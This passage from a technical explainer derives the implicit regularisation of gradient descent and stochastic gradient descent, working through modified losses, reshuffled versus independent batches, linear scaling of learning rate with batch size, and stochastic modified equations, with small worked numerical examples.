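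| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 1.36 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.18 | 5.43 |
| Flattest minimum | 1.20 |

The first four rows fit Barrett and Dherin's account. (Their μ is 0.5 because they multiply it by the mean of the two squared gradient components instead of the sum.) An implicit penalty of that strength would need η = 1, and at η = 1 gradient descent from this point diverges. But with the explicit penalty, the descent still ends well short of the flattest minimum. Like the implicit penalty, the explicit one vanishes wherever the gradient does, so it can act only during the descent. From this starting point, even an arbitrarily large μ would leave the sharpness at about 2.9.

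The run at η = 0.1 converges to a much flatter minimum than the explicit penalty finds. So the claim that no usable learning rate can match the explicit penalty holds only while the modified loss describes the steps. Here the initial residual is −9.2, so ηr is −0.92 and, by the exact law, the first step removes 85% of the imbalance. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar case. From (4, 10) at η = 0.026, gradient descent comes close to the most balanced minimum, x = y = 1, while the first-order modified flow ends near (0.1, 9).

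At η = 0.18, the first step has η|r| = 1.66, so by the same law it multiplies the imbalance by −1.74, increasing its magnitude rather than shrinking it. Barrett and Dherin describe this run as ricocheting across the loss surface before it happens to land near a minimum. It ends near (−2.32, −0.26), at a sharper minimum than the one gradient flow reaches. In this model, then, a larger learning rate leads to a flatter minimum only up to a point.

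Barrett and Dherin also report that stronger explicit regularisation lowers the test error of this model, which they measured at x = 0.5 with a target of 0.6. They attribute the improvement to flatter solutions, but flatness cannot explain a difference between converged runs, because all minima of this model make the same predictions (here 0.3, for a test loss of 0.045). Any difference must come from runs in which ab had not yet converged to 0.6.

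### Does the path always lead to flatter minima?

Barrett and Dherin support their prediction of flatter minima with this model and with experiments on image classifiers, but they also name an exception. The "Mexican hat" loss has a hump in the middle and a circular valley around it, and all of its minima are equally flat. The penalty does not change which minimum is reached, because by symmetry both g and Hg point along the radius, so gradient flow and the modified flow follow the same straight line to the same point on the circle.

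Finite steps can lead to flatter minima without producing a better model. *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) studies linear regression in which each coefficient βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ. As with a and b, each step multiplies uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − η²gᵢ², where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Different minima give different predictions in this model, and the sum of the squared derivatives along the path helps determine which minimum training reaches.

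One experiment used 20 examples with 30 inputs, only three of which affected the target. Larger steps increased the test loss of full-batch gradient descent. The derivatives are largest for those three inputs, so the imbalance shrinks most for their coefficients. When training starts from small weights, the solution it reaches approximately minimises a weighted sum of the |βᵢ|, and a coefficient whose imbalance has shrunk more gets a larger weight in that sum. Large steps therefore penalise the three useful coefficients most. Near the largest learning rate that still converged, gradient descent moved away from the sparse solution, which was too sharp for steps of that size, and settled at a flatter one that predicted worse.

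## What loss does SGD follow when each example is used once per epoch?

The full-batch penalty leaves the minima of L where they are, but the minibatch penalty can move them. It penalises the gradient on each batch, and these gradients can be large at a minimum of L even though they sum to zero.

Smith and colleagues proved that reshuffled SGD has such a penalty. Write Lₖ for the loss on batch k, with the m batches numbered from 0 to m − 1. For small learning rates, the average position after one epoch lies close to gradient flow on

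L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ‖².

The proof compares one epoch with a flow of duration mη, whereas the full-batch proof compares one step with a flow of duration η.

### One epoch to second order

Let gₖ and Hₖ be the gradient and Hessian of Lₖ at the starting point θ. Because L is the average of the batch losses, the gₖ add up to mg and the Hₖ add up to mH.

The step on batch j uses the gradient at a point that the earlier steps have already moved. To leading order they have moved it by −η times the sum of their gradients, so each earlier batch k changes the gradient on batch j by −ηHⱼgₖ. Adding up all m steps gives

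θₘ = θ − mηg + η²S + terms of order m³η³,

where S is the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j.

The term −mηg is the same for every order of the batches. To first order, then, an epoch of SGD ends where a single full-batch step with learning rate mη would end, and the shuffle adds no noise at all. Smith and colleagues call this remarkable, and it depends on using every example exactly once. (Independent draws would leave noise at first order.)

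The order matters only through S. With three batches in the order 0, 1, 2,

S = H₁g₀ + H₂g₀ + H₂g₁.

In the reverse order, 2, 1, 0, it is

S = H₁g₂ + H₀g₂ + H₀g₁.

Together, the two orders contain every product Hⱼgₖ with j ≠ k exactly once. The same is true of any order and its reverse, for any number of batches, because if k comes before j in one, it comes after j in the other. A random shuffle is equally likely to produce either order, so the average of S over all orders is half the sum of all products with j ≠ k.

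The sum over all j and k, including j = k, would be (ΣHⱼ)(Σgₖ) = m²Hg. Taking out the terms with j = k leaves

average of S = ½(m²Hg − Σₖ Hₖgₖ).

### Matching the epoch to a flow

Now let a flow with velocity −g + c run for a time mη, where c is an unknown correction of order η. By the same Taylor series as before, it ends at

θ − mηg + mηc + ½m²η²Hg,

up to terms of order m³η³. The average epoch ends at θ − mηg + ½m²η²Hg − ½η²ΣₖHₖgₖ. The terms in Hg cancel, which leaves

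c = −(η/2m) Σₖ Hₖgₖ.

Each Hₖgₖ is half the gradient of ‖gₖ‖², so c is minus the gradient of (η/4m)Σₖ‖∇Lₖ‖². This is the penalty in the theorem.

The flow's second-order term contains all m² products Hⱼgₖ. The average epoch lacks only the m products with j = k, and the penalty comes from this difference. SGD recomputes the gradient between batches, so its updates already include the effect of each batch on later ones. Within a single step it holds the batch gradient fixed, which also causes the penalty in full-batch training. With one batch per epoch (m = 1), the formula reduces to L + (η/4)‖∇L‖². A single full-batch step with learning rate mη would omit all m² products, and its penalty would be (mη/4)‖∇L‖².

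Wang, Vaysse and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks*, repeat the proof and state the smoothness conditions explicitly. The gradient of every batch loss must be bounded, as must the gradient's first and second derivatives. Their batches are random pieces of a large graph, and cutting out a piece removes connections that the network uses, so the batch losses do not average to the loss on the whole graph. The theorem still applies, with the average of the batch losses in place of L.

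### Why the average is needed

Averaging over orders may look like a convenience, but in general no modified loss exists without it. Shaw and Whalley (2025), in *Randomised Splitting Methods and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the correction to the velocity for one known order. It consists of c plus a part that changes sign when the order is reversed. For two batches in the order 0, 1, that part is

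(η/4)(H₁g₀ − H₀g₁).

Suppose both batch losses are quadratic, so their Hessians are constant. The Jacobian of H₁g₀ − H₀g₁ is then H₁H₀ − H₀H₁, which is antisymmetric. A gradient field must have a symmetric Jacobian, the same condition that ruled out a second-order modified loss for full-batch training. H₁g₀ − H₀g₁ is therefore a gradient only if H₁H₀ = H₀H₁, which means that the two Hessians share an orthogonal set of eigenvectors. Otherwise, a run with a fixed order of batches does not follow gradient flow on any loss, even to first order in η.

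*Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* derives its single-run loss by treating the gradients from the start of the epoch as constants. When averaged over orders, that loss contains a full-gradient penalty with coefficient mη/4, which is m times the coefficient for full-batch descent at the same η. This is consistent with the theorem because the averaged loss also contains terms that favour alignment between the current gradient and the gradient at the start of the epoch, and these terms offset most of the larger penalty.

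### Full gradient and gradient variance

The squared norms of the batch gradients split into two parts. Write gₖ = g + (gₖ − g) and expand the square. The deviations gₖ − g add up to zero over the batches, so the cross terms vanish, and the modified loss becomes

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇Lₖ − ∇L‖².

The first penalty is the same as for full-batch gradient descent at the same learning rate. The second measures how much the gradient varies between batches. An epoch of m full-batch steps would produce only the first penalty, so the second is the entire average effect of splitting the data into batches. Beneventano derives the same variance penalty as the small-step limit of a more general formula.

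### How batch size enters

So far the contents of each batch have been fixed, but in practice the shuffle also determines which examples share a batch, which affects the variance penalty. Suppose four examples have gradients 1, 1, −1 and −1 along a single parameter. If the batches are {1, 1} and {−1, −1}, the mean squared deviation of the batch gradients is 1. If each batch contains one gradient of each sign, it is 0. Of the three ways to split the examples into two pairs, one gives 1 and two give 0, so the average is 1/3.

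Smith and colleagues work out this average in general. Let Xᵢ be the difference between the gradient on example i and the full gradient. The mean of ‖Xᵢ‖² over the N examples is the gradient variance Γ. The deviation of a batch gradient is the mean of its B values of Xᵢ, and squaring that mean gives

(1/B²) × (B squares + B(B − 1) products of different examples).

Each square averages Γ. The products average slightly less than zero: because all the Xᵢ add up to zero, the others add up to −Xᵢ, and the mean product of two different examples is −Γ/(N − 1). Hence the expected squared deviation is

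(Γ/B) × (1 − (B − 1)/(N − 1)) = ((N − B)/(N − 1)) × Γ/B.

For the four examples, N = 4, B = 2 and Γ = 1, and the formula gives (2/3) × (1/2) = 1/3, as it should. The expected modified loss is

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + ((N − B)/(N − 1)) (η/4B) Γ.

The factor (N − B)/(N − 1) corrects for drawing a batch from a finite dataset without repeats. For 50,000 examples and batches of 32, it is 0.9994, and it is zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

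When batches are small, the finite-dataset factor is close to 1, and Γ/B is usually much larger than ‖∇L‖² because the gradients of individual examples differ widely. The penalty is then approximately (η/4B)Γ, so the learning rate and batch size affect it only through their ratio, and doubling both leaves it unchanged. Practitioners already knew a rule of this form, called linear scaling, and Smith and colleagues offer the modified loss as an explanation of why it preserves test accuracy as well as training speed.

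The rule fails for large batches because the full-gradient penalty (η/4)‖∇L‖² depends on η but not on the batch size B. The table shows a made-up example with N = 1,000, ‖∇L‖² = 100, Γ = 10,000 and η/B fixed at 0.0001.

| Batch size B | Learning rate η | Full-gradient penalty | Variance penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.2500 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.0250 | 0.2477 | 0.2727 |
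| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2500 | 0.2252 | 0.4752 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.5000 | 0 | 2.5000 |

From B = 1 to B = 10, the total penalty rises by only 8%. By B = 100 it has nearly doubled, because the two penalties are then about equal. In general, they are equal near B = Γ/‖∇L‖². For larger batches, the penalty behaves like that of full-batch descent, and Smith and colleagues expect the best learning rate to stop depending on the batch size.

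The crossing point moves during training. If training approaches a minimum of L at which some examples still have non-zero gradients, ‖∇L‖² goes to zero but Γ does not. Near such a minimum, the variance penalty dominates at every batch size smaller than the full dataset, and only the finite-dataset factor still causes deviations from the rule.

Scaling the learning rate linearly with the batch size also leaves the accuracy of the approximation roughly unchanged. The theorem requires mη = Nη/B to be small, and it is 0.1 in every row of the table. A larger dataset at the same η/B makes mη larger.

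### Two batches and a minimum that moves

The simplest case in which the minimum moves has one parameter and two batches:

L₀ = ½(θ − 1)² and L₁ = (3/2)(θ + 1)².

The first batch pulls θ towards 1, and the second, which is three times as steep, pulls it towards −1. The gradient of the full loss L is 2θ + 1, so L has its minimum at θ = −0.5.

The batch gradients are θ − 1 and 3(θ + 1). They differ from the full gradient by −(θ + 2) and θ + 2, and the modified loss is

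L + (η/4)(2θ + 1)² + (η/4)(θ + 2)².

The full-gradient penalty is smallest at −0.5 and does not move the minimum. The variance penalty is smallest at −2, where both batch gradients equal −3 and the batches agree. It pulls the minimum to the left, to

θ = −(1 + 2η)/(2 + 2.5η).

At η = 0.1 this is −0.533.

Because everything here is quadratic, the average epoch can also be computed exactly. A step on L₀ turns θ into (1 − η)θ + η, and a step on L₁ turns it into (1 − 3η)θ − 3η. Taking batch 0 first gives

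(1 − η)(1 − 3η)θ − 2η − 3η²,

and taking batch 1 first gives the same expression with +3η² at the end. The average of the two is (1 − 4η + 3η²)θ − 2η. Setting this equal to θ gives the fixed point of the average epoch,

θ = −2/(4 − 3η),

which is −0.541 at η = 0.1.

| | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of L | −0.50000 | −0.50000 |
| Minimum of the modified loss | −0.53333 | −0.50370 |
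| Fixed point of the average epoch | −0.54054 | −0.50378 |

The expansions of the last two positions in powers of η both begin −½ − (3/8)η and first differ at order η². Dividing η by ten cuts the gap about a hundredfold, from 0.0072 to 0.00007. The modified loss therefore predicts the shift correctly to first order, which is all the theorem guarantees.

### When a minimum stays put

At a minimum of L the full gradient is zero, so the modified loss has only the penalty's gradient, (η/2m)ΣₖHₖgₖ. The point can remain a minimum of the modified loss only if this sum is zero. The sum is zero if every gₖ is zero, as happens when the model fits every training example exactly. In that case the point remains a minimum however the examples are batched, and Smith and colleagues note that L and the modified loss then share the same global minima. If the model cannot fit every example exactly, a global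 minimum of L may not even be a local minimum of the modified loss.

So minima generally move unless the model fits every example. The exception is when all batches have the same Hessian H. The sum is then H times Σgₖ, which is zero at a minimum of L even if the individual gₖ are not. The earlier losses, ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)², have equal Hessians, which is why their average epoch ended exactly at the minimum of L. Shaw and Whalley solve a larger problem of the same type, in which every data point contributes a parabola of equal width, and find that the average settles at the true minimum. They add that equal curvature is unrealistic.

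The shift is an error for anyone who wants the minimum of L itself, as statisticians fitting a small model usually do. In *Shuffling the Data, Stretching the Step-size*, Emmanouilidis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Vidal (2026) combine reshuffling with Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, which uses results at two learning rates to cancel the leading part of the error. They prove that the combination reduces the bias further than either technique does alone. In the two-batch example, the average settles at −0.5405 for η = 0.1 and at −0.5195 for η = 0.05. Twice the second minus the first is −0.4984, which reduces the error from 0.02 at the smaller learning rate to 0.0016.

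### What the average leaves out

Individual runs scatter around the average endpoint. In the two-batch example with η = 0.1, a run that starts at the average fixed point, −0.541, moves to −0.386 and then −0.571 if batch 0 comes first, or to −0.678 and then −0.511 if batch 1 comes first. The first step is of order η, but the second mostly cancels it, so the two endpoints lie only 0.03 on either side of the average.

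Over one epoch, that scatter is about as large as the effect of the penalty. Over many epochs the penalty has the larger effect, because it acts in the same direction every epoch while the scatter has a random sign. With a fresh shuffle every epoch at η = 0.1, the two-batch run ends up fluctuating around −0.541 with a standard deviation of 0.039, almost the same as the shift of 0.041. At η = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.0011 and the shift is 0.0038. For small η the shift is proportional to η and the standard deviation to η^1.5. Shaw and Whalley find the same two powers for the typical distance from the minimum, which is of order η in general and of order η^1.5 in their problem with equal curvature, where only the scatter remains.

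This supports Smith and colleagues' expectation that the variance between runs matters less under reshuffling than is commonly supposed, at least near a minimum and for small η, but it isn't a theory of single runs. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) models single runs with a continuous-time random process that imitates reshuffled SGD, and proves that the process converges for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with curvature above a fixed positive level) when the learning rate decays.

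A more serious restriction is the size of mη. The derivation keeps terms of order m²η² and drops those of order m³η³, so the whole epoch has to amount to a small step. Beneventano specifies that mη times the gradients and mη times the curvatures must both be small. Smith and colleagues call this "an extreme approximation", because a typical epoch has many batches. Beneventano lists common settings for training on ImageNet (1.2 million images) in which mη alone lies between about 5 and 470. The graph networks of Wang and colleagues come closer to meeting the condition, because they are trained with at most 15 batches per epoch.

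The modified loss also contains the learning rate η, so it changes whenever η does. Most training schedules lower η in stages, and in the two-batch example each reduction would move the minimum of the modified loss closer to −0.5.

### Running the batches backwards

Smith and colleagues suggest training for two epochs on the same batches, first in the order 0, 1, …, m − 1 and then in reverse, which removes the order-dependent scatter at second order.

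To see why it works, count the products Hⱼgₖ over the two epochs. The pairs within the first epoch and the pairs within the second together supply every product with j ≠ k once, exactly as the average over orders did. In addition, every batch of the first epoch comes before every batch of the second, which supplies all m² products. The total is

2m²Hg − Σₖ Hₖgₖ.

A flow of duration 2mη on L contributes 2m²Hg, so the missing part is again the sum of the Hₖgₖ. Spreading this sum over the longer duration gives the same correction c and the same modified loss. This time, without any averaging, one particular run ends where gradient flow on the modified loss ends, to second order.

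In the two-batch example with η = 0.1, SGD starting from −0.541 ends at −0.529 after using the batches in the order 0, 1, 1, 0, a distance of 0.011 from the start. If it repeats the first order instead (0, 1, 0, 1), it ends at −0.589, a distance of 0.049. If each pair of epochs starts with a fresh shuffle, the long-run standard deviation at the end of each pair falls from 0.039 to 0.012.

Optimisation researchers arrived at the same scheme for a different purpose. Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos (2021), in *Permutation-Based SGD*, call it FlipFlop and want faster convergence to the minimum of L. Their intuition is that later steps in an epoch dilute the contributions of earlier ones, so reversing the next epoch gives each example roughly equal weight over the two. For strongly convex quadratic losses and K epochs, they prove that the mean squared distance from the minimum is at most of order

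1/(N²K²) + 1/(NK⁵),

apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary reshuffling can do no better than order 1/(NK³) when N is much larger than K.

These two terms correspond well to the shift and the scatter. Rajput and colleagues use a learning rate η proportional to 1/(NK), again ignoring logarithms, so the first term is of order η², the same order as a squared shift. The second term falls much faster with K than the 1/(NK³) term for ordinary reshuffling, as it would if the scatter were smaller.

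*Stochastic Extragradient with Flip-Flop Shuffling & Anchoring* (2025) also uses the scheme. Extragradient methods take a trial step before each real one, and the paper requires that an epoch of these steps match a full-batch update to second order. Using each example once makes the first-order terms match. Under ordinary reshuffling, the second-order terms still depend on the order of the examples, so the method runs through each shuffle forwards and then backwards.

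Reversing the batch order does not remove the shift. In the two-batch example, the long-run average is −0.541 with or without the reversal, because both schemes have the same modified loss to this order in η and, in this example, exactly the same average fixed point. Shaw and Whalley find that for plain SGD the distance from the minimum of L remains of order η in general, and they use momentum to reduce it.

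## Does the answer change when batches are drawn independently?

Yes. With independent draws, the gradient-variance penalty disappears from the average motion of SGD, and the variance shows up as random scatter instead.

Write g_B and H_B for the gradient and Hessian of the loss on a random batch. Whatever SGD did earlier, the next batch is equally likely to be any of the possible ones, so g_B averages to the full gradient g. One step from θ therefore ends on average at

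θ − ηg,

which is exactly where a full-batch step ends. Matching this average to a flow repeats the full-batch calculation, so the correction to the velocity is −½Hg and nothing else. The average step follows L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² at every batch size.

Suppose SGD picks one of the two batches in the two-batch example, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and (3/2)(θ + 1)², at random for each step. The average position then changes from θ to (1 − 2η)θ − η. Its fixed point is −0.5, the minimum of L, at every learning rate below 1. Under reshuffling at η = 0.1, by contrast, the average settled at −0.541, and the modified loss had its minimum at −0.533.

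### Repeated batches cancel the bias

Two independent draws can use the same batch twice, which reshuffling forbids. Starting at −0.5 with η = 0.1, the four equally likely pairs of draws lead to these positions:

| Batches used | Position after two steps |
|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | −0.215 |
| 0, then 1 | −0.545 |
| 1, then 0 | −0.485 |
| 1, then 1 | −0.755 |

The average of all four is −0.5. Reshuffling allows only the middle two, which average −0.515. The bias under reshuffling comes from leaving out the repeats, which average −0.485 and would have brought the overall average back to −0.5.

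The same thing happens with m batches. After m steps, the second-order part of the position is η² times the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j. With independent draws, Hⱼ and gₖ are unrelated, so each product averages Hg. Under reshuffling, batch j has to differ from batch k, which lowers the average product to

Hg − (E[H_B g_B] − Hg)/(m − 1),

where E denotes the average over batches. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so after one epoch the two average positions differ by

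(mη²/2)(E[H_B g_B] − Hg).

The expression in brackets is half the gradient of the mean squared deviation of the batch gradients, so over an epoch of duration mη it accounts for the whole variance penalty found for shuffled data.

Independent draws give an unbiased average but much more scatter. Smith and colleagues note that, for a fixed number of batches per epoch, independent draws give scatter of order η and bias of order η², whereas under reshuffling both are of order η². In the two-batch example, the long-run standard deviation with independent draws was 0.254 at η = 0.1 and 0.075 at η = 0.01, compared with 0.039 and 0.0011 with a fresh shuffle every epoch.

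Whether there is a variance penalty can also depend on which loss SGD is compared with. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* distinguishes SGD with replacement, which redraws from a finite dataset, from one-pass SGD, which draws each example fresh from the population. For one pass through a shuffled dataset that is itself a random sample, the average over shuffles has the variance penalty relative to the training loss on that dataset, but the average over datasets does not have it relative to the expected loss on the population, because the successive batches are then independent. The two results are consistent because the training loss already depends on the sample, and averaging over samples cancels the penalty at order η².

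### Adding noise to the modified flow

An ordinary flow can describe the average position but not the scatter. A stochastic differential equation describes both:

dθ = b(θ) dt + σ(θ) dW.

Here b is the drift, the average velocity at θ, and W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path with independent, normally distributed increments. The diffusion matrix σ sets the size and direction of the random kicks, which have mean zero and covariance σσᵀdt over a short time dt.

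Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, chose b and σ to match a single step of SGD. Let C(θ) be the covariance matrix of the batch gradient g_B. One SGD step has

- mean −ηg;
- mean product of any two of its components equal to η² times the corresponding entry of ggᵀ + C;
- mean products of three or more components of order η³ or smaller.

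Over a time η, the stochastic equation has mean displacement ηb + ½η²b′b, up to order η³, where b′ is the Jacobian of b. Setting this equal to −ηg gives the familiar drift. The second line then requires σσᵀ = ηC, and the result is the second-order stochastic modified equation,

dθ = −∇[L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²] dt + (ηC)^(1/2) dW.

Batch size enters only through C. If SGD draws every example in a batch independently, the trace of C is Γ/B, so larger batches reduce the noise without changing the drift.

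The equation does not follow any particular run of SGD. The randomness of SGD comes from its choice of batches, and the Brownian motion has nothing to do with that choice, so there is no natural way to pair a run with a path. What the two share, approximately, is their distribution. Li and colleagues call the equation a weak approximation of order α if, for every fixed time T and every test function φ in a large class that includes all polynomials,

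|E φ(SGD after k steps) − E φ(equation at time kη)| ≤ Kη^α

for all k up to T/η, with a constant K that does not depend on η. Taking φ(θ) = θ compares the means, and adding φ(θ) = θ² compares the variances. A strong approximation would have to keep individual paths close together. One advantage of the weak kind is that the steps of SGD need not be normally distributed. In the two-batch example each step has only two possible outcomes, but at this order only the means and covariances of the steps matter.

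Li and colleagues prove that their equation has order 2. They also simulated one-parameter problems, averaging over 10¹² runs. The errors shrank like η², even for a pair of losses whose cubic terms violate one of the theorem's conditions.

The original proof requires the losses to have derivatives up to order seven, with limited growth. *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I* (Li, Tai and E, 2018) requires only about four derivatives of L, in a weak sense that allows some kinks. It still assumes that the gradient on each example changes at a bounded rate. The constant K depends on the test function, the training time, the number of parameters and those bounds, and the proof does not estimate it tightly.

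### Descent first, then fluctuation

Li and colleagues completely solve a case in which two examples have losses (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², up to a constant, and SGD picks one at random for each step. The approximating stochastic differential equation has drift −2(1 + η)θ and noise of the same strength everywhere. From a starting point θ₀, its mean decays as θ₀e^(−2(1+η)t), while its variance rises from zero towards η/(1 + η). Solving the SGD recursion directly gives a long-run variance of η/(1 − η), so the two variances differ only at order η².

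The drift dominates early in training until the noise overtakes it. Li and colleagues place this transition where the mean distance from the minimum equals the standard deviation. With θ₀ = 1 and η = 0.005, their formula gives a transition at about step 264. Averages over 5,000 runs of SGD agreed well with the predicted mean and variance.

In that example the two losses have the same curvature. When the curvatures differ, the noise depends on position, and the gradient variance can affect where runs spend their time without moving the mean. In the earlier two-batch example, C = (θ + 2)², so the noise is weaker on the left. At η = 0.1 the mean of the stochastic equation settles at −0.5, but its probability density peaks at −0.565. Runs spend more time where the noise is weak, and longer excursions to the right offset this in the mean.

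### What the order of the approximation buys

Most applications use a simpler stochastic equation with drift −∇L, which omits the (η/4)‖∇L‖² term. This equation is a weak approximation of order 1, but Li and colleagues observe that gradient flow without noise is too. The noise has covariance of order η, so omitting it changes the mean of a test function by order η, as does omitting the correction to the drift.

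The table compares these equations on the two-batch example, starting at θ = 0.5 and running for ten steps with η = 0.1.

| | Mean position | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with independent batches | −0.393 | 0.084 |
| Gradient flow on L | −0.365 | 0 |
| First-order equation with noise | −0.365 | 0.077 |
| Second-order equation | −0.389 | 0.067 |

The drift correction cuts the error in the mean about eightfold. But for the variance, the second-order equation is less accurate here than the simpler noisy equation. Both errors in the variance are of order η², so the order alone does not determine which is smaller at η = 0.1.

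*Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* therefore computes the error itself. For an equation of order 1, the difference in the mean of a test function is Kη plus terms of order η². The dissertation gives a formula for K that measures how far the chosen drift and diffusion differ from those of the second-order equation. The results also cover learning rates that change during training.

The dissertation applies the formula to one-pass linear regression. With a single input x of mean zero, the gradient on one example has variance

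κ²(k − 1)(θ − θ*)² + κs²,

where κ is the variance of x, θ* is the best parameter, s² is the variance of the errors in the targets, and k is the kurtosis of x, which is large when extreme inputs are common. The first part vanishes at the best parameter, but the second does not. Because of this residual noise, the stochastic equations usually have a smaller error than gradient flow, though their ranking depends on the batch size and the kurtosis.

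None of these error results covers reshuffled SGD. They require each step's randomness to be independent of the past, and under reshuffling the batches still available depend on the ones already used. Smith and colleagues raise the same objection to explanations of SGD's success that rely on a stochastic equation. They add that the noise vanishes as η → 0, so noise can only matter at a finite learning rate, where SGD and the usual first-order equation may behave differently. (They name the second-order equation as an exception, and support their argument with an experiment that takes several steps on each batch.)

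The theorems also hold only for a fixed training time T. Li and colleagues note that, at a fixed η, one can easily construct systems on which the approximation fails once T is large enough. This limit matters for the slow drift along a manifold of minima, which takes time of order 1/η and so exceeds any fixed T when η is small enough.

### A modified loss for known batches

Another approach is to keep track of which batches the run used and in what order. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* does this with a modified loss that depends on the starting point θ₀, because for a known order of batches there is generally no modified loss that depends only on the current parameters.

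Matching a flow to the steps fixes the correction only at θ₀, so there is some freedom in how to extend it to other points. If g₀ keeps its value from θ₀ while H₁ varies with θ, then H₁(θ)g₀(θ₀) is the gradient of the dot product g₁(θ)·g₀(θ₀). For n steps on batches 0 to n − 1, with average loss L̄, the resulting modified loss is

L̄ + (nη/4)‖∇L̄‖² − (η/n) Σⱼ gⱼ(θ)·Σₖ gₖ(θ₀),

where the inner sum runs over the batches k that come before j. The last term, which rewards alignment with earlier gradients, also rewards longer gradients, but the second term discourages those.

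The two-batch example starts from θ₀ = −0.5 with η = 0.1. For the order 0, 1, the last term of the modified loss adds a slope of 0.225, which pushes θ to the left. Gradient flow on the modified loss ends at −0.536, and SGD ends at −0.545. For the order 1, 0, the added slope is −0.075, the flow ends at −0.488, and SGD ends at −0.485. Gradient flow on L would stay at −0.5 in both cases.

The number of steps n can be as small as two, so nη can be small even when η times the number of steps in an epoch is not. The next n steps then need a new modified loss.

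### Averaging the corrected losses

With n = 1 the dependence on the starting point disappears. A step on one batch is a full-batch step on that batch's loss L_B, so its modified loss is L_B + (η/4)‖g_B‖². Ziyin and colleagues start from this correction for a fixed batch and then average it over batches. Leaving out weight decay, they obtain the entropic loss,

L + (η/4) E‖g_B‖².

Ziyin and colleagues call the second term of their formula an effective entropy, by analogy with thermodynamics, and its gradient an entropic force. The formula is the same as the modified loss for reshuffled data, so it predicts the average endpoint of an epoch under reshuffling, as long as the epoch is a small step. But their derivation does not use the order of the batches, and it does not justify using the formula to describe the average position when batches are drawn independently.

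The problem is the averaging step. For one batch, the flow on the corrected loss ends at θ − ηg_B, up to an error of order η³, because the correction cancels the ½η²H_B g_B term that arises as the gradient changes along the path. The average of these endpoints over batches is therefore θ − ηg to the same order, which is the correct mean for one SGD step.

Flow on the averaged loss behaves differently. The correction still subtracts ½η²E[H_B g_B], but the path now bends according to the full loss, which adds only ½η²Hg. After a time η, the flow ends at

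θ − ηg − ½η²(E[H_B g_B] − Hg),

again up to order η³. It misses the average SGD step at order η², the same order as the effect the correction is meant to capture. Averaging the losses averages the velocities at each point, but the average of several endpoints is not the endpoint of the average flow.

In the two-batch example at θ = −0.5 and η = 0.1, one SGD step ends at −0.35 or −0.65, with an average of −0.5. Flow on the entropic loss moves to −0.507 and eventually settles at −0.533. This difference disappears if all batches have the same Hessian, or at a point where the model fits every example. Otherwise, the entropic loss does not generally predict the mean iterate of SGD with independent batches.

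The loss for n known batches has the same gap when averaged over independent draws, because L̄ varies between draws. Averaging works for a complete reshuffled epoch because L̄ always equals L there.

### Movement along a symmetry

The entropic loss can still be right about other quantities. In the two-parameter model with output abx, multiplying a by a constant and dividing b by the same constant leaves the loss on every example unchanged. By the exact law for this model, an SGD step on a single example multiplies the imbalance a² − b², which gradient flow conserves, by 1 − η²x²r², where r is the residual on that example. With independent draws, the average factor is

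1 − η²E[x²r²].

Flow on the entropic loss for a time η shrinks the imbalance by the same factor, to order η².

Suppose two examples both have x = 1, with targets 1.5 and 0.5. The minima of L lie on ab = 1, where the residuals are ±0.5. From (2, 0.5) with η = 0.1, one step leads to (2.025, 0.6) or (1.975, 0.4). The average position is unchanged, but the imbalance falls from 3.75 to 3.741 in both cases, because b changes more than a and the change in imbalance depends on the squares of these steps. Later steps pull ab back towards 1 while changing the imbalance only slightly, so the run drifts along the valley towards flatter minima.

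The stochastic modified equation predicts the same fall in the imbalance. The full gradient is zero at (2, 0.5), so the whole change comes from the diffusion. The entropic loss produces this change through the drift instead. It correctly predicts the change in the imbalance but not the first movement of the average position.

This agreement extends beyond the two-parameter model. Ziyin and colleagues study symmetries that multiply the parameters by e^(sA), where A is a fixed matrix and s is any number. If A is symmetric and the loss on every example has the symmetry, each batch gradient is perpendicular to Aθ. An SGD step then changes the conserved quantity θᵀAθ by exactly η²g_BᵀAg_B. Flow on the entropic loss for a time η changes it by the average of this amount over batches, with an error of order η³. The entropic loss can therefore predict how independent minibatches move the parameters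 along a symmetry direction, even when it does not predict the parameters' mean position.

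## What happens when the updates of one epoch add up to a large step?

The modified loss for shuffled data is reliable only when mη, the learning rate summed over an epoch, is small. Beneventano calculated mη for some common settings.

| Dataset and network | Learning rate η | Batch size B | mη |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 0.01–0.1 | 32–64 | 9.4–190 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.001–0.1 | 64 | 0.8–78 |
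| CIFAR-100, ResNet (BiT) | 0.0003–0.03 | 4,096 | 0.004–0.36 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.001–0.1 | 256 | 4.7–470 |

Most of these recipes also use momentum of 0.9, which makes each step about ten times longer in effect.

A large mη is a problem because the small-step theorem comes from a series in mηλ. Along a direction with curvature λ, m full-batch steps move the parameters by about

−mηg × (1 − mηλ/2 + (mηλ)²/6 − …),

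and the theorem keeps only the first two terms in the brackets. At mηλ = 10, the three terms shown are 1, −5 and 16.7, although the whole series adds up to only 0.1. Lowering the learning rate does not necessarily help. Sharpness often rises during training until it is of order 1/η, and then mηλ is of order m whatever the learning rate. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 64, m is 781.

### Gradient descent plus one extra step

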